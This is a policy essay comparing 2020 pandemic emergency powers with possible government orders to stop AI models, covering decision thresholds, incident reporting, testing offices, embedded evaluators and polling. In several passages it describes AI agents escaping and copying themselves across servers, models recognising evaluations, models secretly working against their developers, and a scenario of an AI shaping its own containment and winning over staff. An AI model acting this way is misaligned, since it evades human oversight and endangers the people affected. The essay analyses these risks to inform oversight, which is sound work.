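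A government that wants early warning should probably focus less on shortening the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 48 and more on making companies search for incidents. It could require them to search their agents' records at fixed intervals and report how much they searched, even when they found nothing. Those reports would also supply the missing denominator for an incident count. Wasil and colleagues suggested that officials regularly interview developers' employees and set up a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, several employees are worried but do not know whom to call.

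Reports also need to reach someone who can use them. A notice under SB 53 goes to California's emergency services office, which has no duty to protect an Australian health portal. Services Australia left OpenAI's email unread for a day and a half.

### When a doubtful warning justifies an order

An official with a test result and no victims needs some way of deciding whether the evidence is good enough. One simple rule is to act if

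p × a × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *a* is the share of the loss that the order would avert, *L* is the loss if nobody acts, and *C* is the cost of the order. The left side is the loss that the official can expect to prevent.

In an invented example, a dangerous model would cause $500 billion of damage. An order to stop it would prevent $250 billion of that damage and cost $5 billion in lost business and lost benefits to users. The order breaks even when *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is 5 ÷ 250, or 2 per cent. An official who is 97 per cent sure that the model is harmless should therefore still stop it, because the remaining 3 per cent chance of danger is above the break-even point.

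To estimate *p* after a test, the official needs to know how common dangerous models are and how often the test is wrong. Suppose that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, that the test catches 90 per cent of those, and that it also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
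| Safe models | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are real, so *p* is about 8 per cent after an alarm. The figure is low because nearly every model tested is safe, so even a small error rate produces more false positives than true ones. Critics doubted the Santa Clara survey for the same reason. But 8 per cent is still four times the break-even figure. An order would prevent about $21 billion of expected damage at a cost of $5 billion, so it is worth issuing even though 11 in 12 alarms are false. Without an alarm, *p* falls to about 0.1 per cent and the official should not issue an order.

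If the figures are roughly right, this answers the demand that officials prove the danger before they act. It also means that even under a good system, officials would be wrong most of the times they used the power. That would do little to build public trust, and a developer whose model was safe would have a legitimate complaint.

But the rule depends on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous, and nobody knows what it is. If 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous rather than 1 in 100, an alarm from the same test means that *p* is only about 0.9 per cent, and the rule no longer justifies the order. The threshold is a base rate of around 1 in 440. There have been far too few frontier models to estimate the base rate, and no catastrophes. In 2020 epidemiologists could at least revise their estimates every week as people fell ill.

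*L* is just as uncertain. If the damage would be $50 billion instead of $500 billion, the break-even probability rises to 20 per cent and the official should ignore the alarm. If the loss is extremely large, the calculation stops being useful. At $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the order breaks even when *p* is 1 in 10,000. The probability is higher than that even for models that passed the test, since about 1 in 900 of them is dangerous. Under the rule, officials would then stop every model whatever the test showed, and anyone could justify any order by imagining a bad enough outcome.

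This objection has no fully satisfying answer. Refusing to consider very large losses would be odd, since they are the reason for having the power. But officials can compare an order with other possible orders as well as with doing nothing. If a 30-day delay would avert nearly as much of the loss as a permanent ban, they should choose the ban only if the small additional loss it averts justifies its extra cost. They should also count the dangers an order creates, such as taking a security tool away from the people who defend hospitals. And they can give more weight to the parts of the calculation they can check, particularly the test's error rates and the cost of the order.

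A cheap second test helps a lot. If a model also triggers a second test with the same error rates, *p* rises from 8 per cent to 45 per cent. If it passes, *p* falls back to 1 per cent, below the break-even point. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent. A model that detects one evaluation may well detect the next, in which case passing the second test adds very little evidence.

### The three cases

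In the hospital case, officials can count the hospitals that have closed and the patients who have been moved, and can see whether the numbers are rising. The probability that the danger is real is close to 100 per cent, so the decision depends on *a*, the share of the remaining loss that switching off a model would avert. If $20 billion of damage is still to come, an order that costs $5 billion has to prevent at least a quarter of it to be worthwhile. That is plausible if the attackers are using the developer's servers, but not if they have a copy of the weights. A brief shutdown might show which is true, because officials could see whether the attacks stopped, though clever attackers could pause during it.

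In the escaped-agents case, officials have no harm to count, but they can count the agents. The Hugging Face attack suggests that their first estimate could be wrong by a factor of several hundred. An order that disconnected two servers would be useless if there were 700 agents on many more servers. Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent to the laboratories of 2020, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these companies watch their systems for signs of AI models copying themselves. If the number of copies is growing, officials can calculate a doubling time and use it as they would with infections, without waiting for damage.

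A search order is also much cheaper than a shutdown order. A search order that cost cloud companies $50 million and prevented a tenth of a possible $500 billion loss would be worth giving if the loss had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Officials could therefore give the order on the first day, when they knew almost nothing.

The critics are entirely right only in the test-result case, because there is nothing to count and waiting will not produce a count unless the developer releases the model. Officials have to choose between trusting an imperfect test and ignoring it. Holding the release briefly to run a different test is easier to defend than allowing the release or banning the model. If a month's delay cost $500 million and did as much good as the $5 billion order, it would break even at a probability of 0.2 per cent, far below the 8 per cent that follows an alarm. But the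 hold would be of little use if the testers could only repeat the same kind of evaluation. They would need access to records of how the model behaved inside the company when nothing indicated that it was being tested.

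## Where the expertise lies: health agencies and AI companies

A government that wants such records has to ask the developer for them. Critics of the COVID-19 precedent see a basic difference here, because in 2020 governments employed their own experts on disease. But expertise includes knowledge of the science, access to the evidence, enough staff to act, and the legal standing to advise or decide, and an agency can have one of these without the others. In 2020 the US health agencies knew the science well and had considerable standing, but they were short of evidence and, locally, of staff. The US government's AI testers know their science too, but there are very few of them, they see only what companies show them, and nobody has to act on what they find.

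### What the health agencies had in 2020

When the pandemic began, the CDC had about 11,000 employees and an annual budget of about $8 billion, which also paid for work on smoking, diabetes and injuries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical tests, had about 18,000 employees and a budget of $5.9 billion. A little under half of the FDA's budget came from fees it charges the companies it regulates.

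Scientists at the CDC had studied two earlier dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Chinese researchers published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, and within about ten days the CDC had a test that could confirm the first US case. But the CDC underestimated how often people without symptoms spread the virus, which is partly why it did not advise the general public to wear masks until 3 April.

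Health agencies lacked data more than expertise. States report cases to the CDC voluntarily, and in 2020 some laboratories still sent results by fax. For much of that year, one of the best national counts of tests came from a volunteer project at The Atlantic magazine. In July the federal health department told hospitals to send their bed numbers to a new system instead of the CDC.

State and local health departments did much of the practical work but were short of staff. Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press found in July 2020 that these departments had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had estimated in April that the country needed about 100,000 more contact tracers.

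The CDC mostly gave advice, although on 31 January it quarantined 195 Americans who had returned from Wuhan, its first such order in over fifty years. The FDA could make binding decisions, and its results were mixed. It initially required laboratories to get emergency authorisation before using their own tests. This delayed testing while the CDC's kits were faulty, and the FDA relaxed the rule only on 29 February. In October it required two months of safety data before authorising a vaccine, despite White House objections. Ohio's health director, Amy Acton, signed the state's stay-at-home order herself.

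Epidemiologists could estimate how many more people would catch the virus if a school reopened, but their expertise could not settle how many infections a term of lessons was worth. Denmark reopened classrooms for younger children in April 2020, while many American districts taught online into 2021. Even seemingly technical advice affected schooling. The CDC's advice to keep pupils six feet apart, which it cut to three feet in March 2021, determined whether a whole class could fit in its room. The CDC also had no special knowledge of the economy, so governors had to weigh lost jobs against infections themselves. Similarly, an AI testing office could report how well a model breaks into networks, but its expertise would not settle whether stopping the model is worth the loss to its users.

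### The American and British testing offices

CAISI, the US office that tests AI models, has roughly 30 staff and has conducted more than 40 evaluations, according to Rasser. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test their models before release. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. At its 2020 budget, the CDC would have spent that three-year total of $30 million in about a day and a half.

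Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the office's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. But the office struggles to hire more people like him because companies pay much better. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the government should recruit experts for limited "tours of duty".

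CAISI's weakest point is its standing in government. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 order, and Chris Fall, who then led the office, reportedly had a briefing on what the model could do. Cabinet members and White House advisers fought over the decision among themselves after a warning from Amazon, and neither the test nor the briefing appears to have made much difference to the outcome.

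The office has since become weaker. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. The CDC also faced political pressure in 2020, when appointees in the health department tried to change its weekly scientific reports. But the CDC kept publishing the reports, so doctors and journalists outside government could still read them.

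Britain has invested more in its UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) than the US has in CAISI. Estimates of the gap vary, partly because people compare different budgets. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer adds a share of a government loan, which brings CAISI to $15 million this year, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both estimates imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff. The safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is an imperfect measure of competence, since CAISI may have passed on its findings privately.

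UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but ministers seem more likely to hear from it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its main weakness is that most of the models it tests belong to American companies, and the June order cut off its access to two of them. Germany founded its own institute only in 2026 and will probably have the same problem.

More money would help CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the office in law and give it $20 million a year, thinks it needs about $100 million. Rasser cites an estimate of $84 million from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The money would pay for staff and computers, but it would not give CAISI the right to see information that a company wanted to withhold.

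On 4 October 2026, Trump announced his newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. But Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

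Clayton's group could get a warning to the president within minutes, but it isn't set up to check whether the warning is true. The White House has given few details. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which summarises the charter from other media, describes a committee of senior officials with 120 days to write a report. The charter does not appear to provide for a technical staff. The report is to cover whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The personnel chief, Scott Kupor, could help by making it easier for CAISI to hire.

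### Why access matters more than general knowledge

A virologist in Seattle could study the same virus as one in Wuhan once somebody had sent a sample, but an AI researcher outside OpenAI cannot study an unreleased OpenAI model unless the company allows it. Even with permission, the model may refuse the researcher's dangerous requests, which shows that the safeguards work but reveals little about what the model could do without them. Evaluators therefore need a version with the safeguards removed, and enough computing power to run it thousands of times on long tasks.

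They also need records from inside the company. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions:

- Does training reward such behaviour?
- Can evaluations provoke it?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
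- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

An outsider with access to the finished model could make some progress on the second question. Answering the others requires training data, copies of the model saved during training, records of what it did while in use, and the output of the company's monitoring systems.

Records matter most when the behaviour is rare, because an outside team's skill cannot make up for seeing far fewer runs. If a model tries to copy itself once in every 100,000 runs, a team that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A company that searched the records of a billion runs would expect to find about 10,000 examples, if its search could recognise them.

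The inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face also depended on the company's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research could count the agents only because OpenAI invited them to examine its evidence. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, by contrast, federal investigators have a legal right to the flight recorders. Governments can sue an AI company to force it to hand over documents, but usually not in time for an emergency. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

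### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outsiders can examine that material and publish their conclusions about the risks.

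The two companies have since made quite different arrangements:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company computers and employee-like access |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report | Narrow access, and needs approval to publish |
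| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and the systems that monitor models | Sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
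| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute, but it cannot veto METR's findings. These terms followed some hard bargaining, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish.

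OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, has more restrictive terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

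Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right, because a worried employee is among the likeliest sources of an early warning and may not want to ask the company for permission to talk.

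The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors they select. This slightly overstates the problem, because CAISI and UK AISI also test models, though they too need the companies' consent. The evaluators it proposes would be of limited use in an emergency. They would mainly publish reports, which may come out months after they start work, whereas an official deciding whether to stop a model would need to hear from them within hours.

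### Resident inspectors and borrowed experts

Wasil and colleagues had gone further in 2024, proposing that the government place its own auditors inside companies whose AI systems affect national security, with privileged access to security information. They based the idea on the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every operating power plant and rotates them after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. The plant's owner doesn't choose the inspectors or decide which parts of the plant they see.

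The recommended employee interviews already have counterparts in nuclear security and aviation. A proposed emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate government departments and alert national security advisers. It would need both CAISI's technical knowledge and the Super Intelligence Force's access to the president, which currently sit in separate US government bodies. Regular drills would show whether the unit's warnings reached anyone who could act on them.

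Inspectors and interviews help only if someone in the company understands the danger. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the AI system suggests improvements to its own containment, and the company's scientists do not always understand why the changes should work. The system also wins over employees by producing useful research. Interviews with those employees might falsely reassure an inspector, which is another reason to also give inspectors the records.

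It may be enough for a government to draw on outside experts, as health agencies did throughout the pandemic. University and commercial laboratories did much of the testing in 2020. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London produced forecasts that influenced the British government, and manufacturers developed the vaccines and ran the trials. Likewise, the government of a country with a good supply of independent AI evaluators would not need to employ them all.

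Borrowing outside expertise worked in the pandemic for reasons that only partly apply to AI. Many laboratories could obtain the virus, so they could check each other's results and argue about them in public. Vaccine makers held most of the evidence about their own products, but they needed the FDA's permission to sell them and had to give it detailed trial data, which its staff could reanalyse instead of taking the companies' word for the results. This suggests that the US government could manage with a fairly small AI office if it had the right to see the evidence and employed enough people who could interpret it. CAISI's staff might be able to supervise groups like METR and Apollo, but they would need a law requiring developers to give those groups access and let them report directly to the government.

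### What a government could verify in the three cases

A government can confirm the emergency by itself only in the hospital case. Officials can see that hospitals have closed, and the government's cyber investigators can examine the hospitals' computers with the owners' help. The investigators would probably need the developer's records to find out which model the attackers used, and the developer would have none if the attackers were running their own copy of the model.

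If a cloud company found an escaped agent on its servers and handed over the data, government experts could probably establish that the agent was acting without supervision. They could not easily tell how many others there were or who had built them, as Hugging Face found in July.

In the test-result case, officials would need the developer's permission to repeat the test, unless they could use a law such as the Defense Production Act to demand the data. With permission, they might get an answer quickly. Rasser thinks an office could check a specific claim within 72 hours if it had already tested the model and could compare the claim with its earlier results. UK AISI is probably better equipped for this than CAISI, though neither could easily show that the model had not recognised the test. Checking would be harder for a model that the company uses internally and does not plan to release,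 because the agreements on testing before release might not cover it and officials might never learn that there was a result to check.

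## Public and expert agreement that an emergency exists

Even if the government's own testers confirm a danger, the official who declares an emergency needs other people to agree that one exists. Polls don't fully support either part of the claim, made by critics of the COVID-19 precedent, that the public accepted there was an emergency in 2020 but would not accept one over AI. Americans were divided about the virus on the day Donald Trump declared a national emergency, and by the autumn of 2026 most of them thought AI was dangerous. They agree much less on what the government should do about AI and whom they would trust to do it.

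"Agreement" can mean accepting any of four claims: that there is a danger, that it is an emergency now, that the government should take a particular step, or that a particular person should have the power to take it. For example, someone who expects AI to kill everybody in 2060 may see no emergency this year, and a person who wants a model switched off tonight may not want Trump or the governor of California to have the power to do it.

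### Why an emergency order needs agreement

The stay-at-home orders of 2020 depended on people choosing to obey, because the police could not watch every household. *Polarization and Public Health* (Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020) uses phone location data to show that people in more Republican counties cut their movements less, even after accounting for local rules and case numbers.

Governors also needed legislators' support. Michigan's legislature declined to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency declaration at the end of April 2020. She continued under a 1945 law with no time limit until the state's supreme court struck that law down in October. Officials needed protection from political backlash, too. Amy Acton, who signed Ohio's stay-at-home order, resigned in June 2020 after weeks of protests outside her home.

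An order to stop one AI model needs far less public cooperation than the pandemic orders of 2020 did. When Anthropic switched off two models within hours in June 2026, its customers had no choice. An order for everyone to stop running a model they had already downloaded would be more like the pandemic orders. But for most AI orders, public agreement would matter mainly afterwards, when legislators decided whether to renew the power and voters decided whether to punish the person who used it.

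### What Americans agreed on in 2020

Marist, polling for NPR and PBS NewsHour, asked people on 13 and 14 March 2020, the day of Trump's emergency declaration and the day after, whether the coronavirus was a real threat or people were blowing it out of proportion. The table also includes polls by the Pew Research Center and KFF, a health policy organisation.

| Poll, 2020 | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
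|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist, 13–14 March | 835 | The virus is a real threat | 56% | 76% | 40% |
| Pew, 19–24 March | 11,537 | Closing most businesses except food shops and pharmacies is necessary | 71% | 81% | 61% |
| KFF, 15–20 April | 1,202 | Strict shelter-in-place rules are worth it to protect people | 80% | 94% | 61% |
| Pew, 7–12 April | 4,917 | Greater concern is that states will lift restrictions too quickly | 66% | 81% | 51% |
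| Pew, 29 April–5 May | 10,957 | Greater concern is that states will lift restrictions too quickly | 68% | 87% | 47% |

Little more than half the public thought the threat was real when Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency. Within two weeks, Pew's March poll found that 95 per cent thought it necessary to restrict international travel and 90 per cent to close schools. Broad agreement therefore came after officials had acted, and their actions may have been part of the reason for it.

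The agreement did not last, and a government that waited for lasting agreement in 2020 would not have acted. The last two rows of the table use the same question, and the total hardly changed between them, but the gap between the parties grew from 30 points to 40 in about three weeks. The parties' views of the danger also moved apart. Pew asked in mid-March and again in July whether the virus was a major threat to the health of the US population. The share of Democrats who thought so rose from 59 to 85 per cent, and the share of Republicans from 33 to 46 per cent.

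### What the AI polls asked

In an online poll of 2,064 US adults, 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI will destroy humanity. Public First, a London research firm, conducted the poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that another 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The 17 per cent figure was the same among people who had voted for the right and for the left in 2024.

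The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the poll in an article on emergency powers and described the other 46 per cent as people who think the event significantly or moderately likely. That overstates their view slightly, because people can see a moderate risk of something without expecting it to happen. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that AI could destroy humanity "one day". The 17 per cent is therefore evidence that people believe there is a danger, but not of when they expect it.

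Other polls on the danger produced quite different results because their questions differed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October found that 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. The attack on Hugging Face, the breach of the Australian Medicare portal and the resignations at AI companies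 all came between those two polls and seem to have changed few minds on this question.

None of these questions was about whether AI is an emergency now. The closest is from a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In that poll, 77 per cent said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But voters who want Congress to act quickly may not want anyone else to act without its approval.

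Public support for pausing AI development depends heavily on the options a poll offers. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a Public First poll that offered two positions: AI is already good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or development should continue for the sake of significant benefits. In the United States, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Support for a pause in the five other countries polled ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. In a September poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*,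 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be a good thing, 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer.

Large majorities favour slower AI development, but this is a weak guide to how people would receive an emergency order, which would usually stop one model or impose a month-long halt. The 86 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll who want companies to meet independent safety standards are supporting ordinary regulation rather than an emergency stop.

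People agree least on who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 54 per cent assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the technology industry, and 51 per cent assigned it to the federal government. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 per cent of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which most people had confidence in the government's ability, though that confidence might not outlast a change of president.

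### How the parties compare with March 2020

Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, finds the relative lack of party division over AI striking, in comments published by the university's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The division is smaller than over immigration or inflation, but not clearly smaller than it was early in the pandemic. On the Politico question, 58 per cent of people on the left and 44 per cent of those on the right wanted a pause, a gap of 14 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. The gap over closing businesses was 20 points in late March 2020, when people were already living with the closures.

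So far, most Americans have given up nothing because of restrictions on AI. An emergency order could take away a tool that people use at work, or hurt pension funds that own shares in AI companies, and its supporters might then divide as supporters of the pandemic orders did in April 2020. Agreement on AI could instead last longer than it did in the pandemic, because an order against a model would not close schools or churches. Nobody can tell which will happen from polls taken before a long shutdown.

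### What the experts dispute

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, published a paper on the pace of AI with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper has more than 20 authors and cites tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Some employees of AI companies have given much graver warnings. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade.

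Surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, have found less alarm. Its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

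Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence and has long dismissed the idea that they threaten human survival. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI, but in 2023 he asked the US Senate for a new agency to oversee AI. Someone can doubt that a model is AGI and still think it dangerous, because it does not have to match human professionals in every occupation to shut down a hospital.

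Epidemiologists disagreed by similar margins at the start of the pandemic. On 16 and 17 March 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 18 infectious disease experts how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year. The combined estimate was about 200,000, with a plausible range from around 20,000 to more than a million. On 17 March John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, called the data utterly unreliable and described a scenario with 10,000 American deaths, though he accepted that the evidence could not rule out a far worse outcome. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard replied the next day that officials knew enough to act. They disagreed about whether a drastic order could be justified before anyone had good figures, more than about whether the virus was dangerous.

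Much of that argument ended quickly as deaths rose. The United States passed 10,000 deaths on 6 April and 20,000 on 11 April, so the low estimates had proved wrong within four weeks. Experts disputed other matters, such as masks, airborne transmission and school closures, for much longer. In October three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for an end to general restrictions, and others organised a public reply within days.

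A year without an AI catastrophe would not prove Hubinger or the superforecasters wrong, because both estimates are consistent with no catastrophe by 2030. A destructive attack would prove that AI can be dangerous, but it might not change LeCun's mind, because his claim is about how capable the present kind of model can become. Officials could reduce the problem by asking experts a narrower question than whether AI threatens humanity. Specialists who disagree about extinction could still agree that a particular model can break into hospital networks without help.

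### Sanders, the Cato Institute and the president

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI "is a national emergency" and demanded immediate action from Congress. He acknowledged that AI might develop safely without new laws, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports. He said polls show that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81 per cent think Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI.

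The 70 per cent figure comes from a Gallup survey that asked whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*, and 71 per cent were opposed. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, such as water and energy, and many others mentioned traffic, pollution or the cost of living. Only a small remainder objected mainly to AI itself. In the March survey, 53 per cent also opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The 70 per cent figure measures opposition to local data centres and cannot be used to answer any of the four questions about an emergency.

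The source of the 81 per cent is unclear, since Sanders named no poll in the passage that The New Republic quotes. Two similar questions produced lower numbers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 54 per cent of registered voters said that Congress was not taking the risks seriously enough or at all, according to CNA. Even if the 81 per cent is accurate, it measures opinion about what Congress should do, and people could hold that opinion because they fear for their jobs.

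Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he announced on 3 September and presented with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, the Los Angeles Times reports. Development of the most advanced systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy those systems. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

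Sanders's proposed ban is not an emergency power, because it needs no finding by an official and never lapses. He used the word "emergency" to hurry Congress towards permanent legislation, much as other politicians have spoken of a housing emergency. The bill had poor prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress, and he plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

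The Cato Institute's reply acknowledged that Sanders had not invoked any legal power, but objected that calling AI an emergency now could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack, came later. It compared his speech with earlier fears about the Y2K computer bug and about GPT-2, a 2019 text generator that now looks very basic. It also argued that requiring government approval for new technology would rule out the best outcomes along with the worst. It said officials should prepare now for true emergencies and decide how to limit the powers they would use.

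Only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Trump has refused to slow AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Their disapproval does not legally require him to declare an emergency.

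Trump's general position may not predict what he would do in a crisis. At a rally on 28 February 2020, he used the same word, "hoax", for Democrats' criticism of his response to the coronavirus, and two weeks later he declared a national emergency. In June 2026 his administration stopped two AI models while he was promoting the industry. A president who opposes slowing the whole field could still act against one model, particularly if he thought foreigners were misusing it. He would be much less likely to act on a prediction by the scientists whose warnings he has dismissed.

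### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

Research on storm warnings has tested whether false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes in places that differed in the share of recent warnings that were false alarms. They estimated that a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where that share was one standard deviation higher, which supports Cato's worry.

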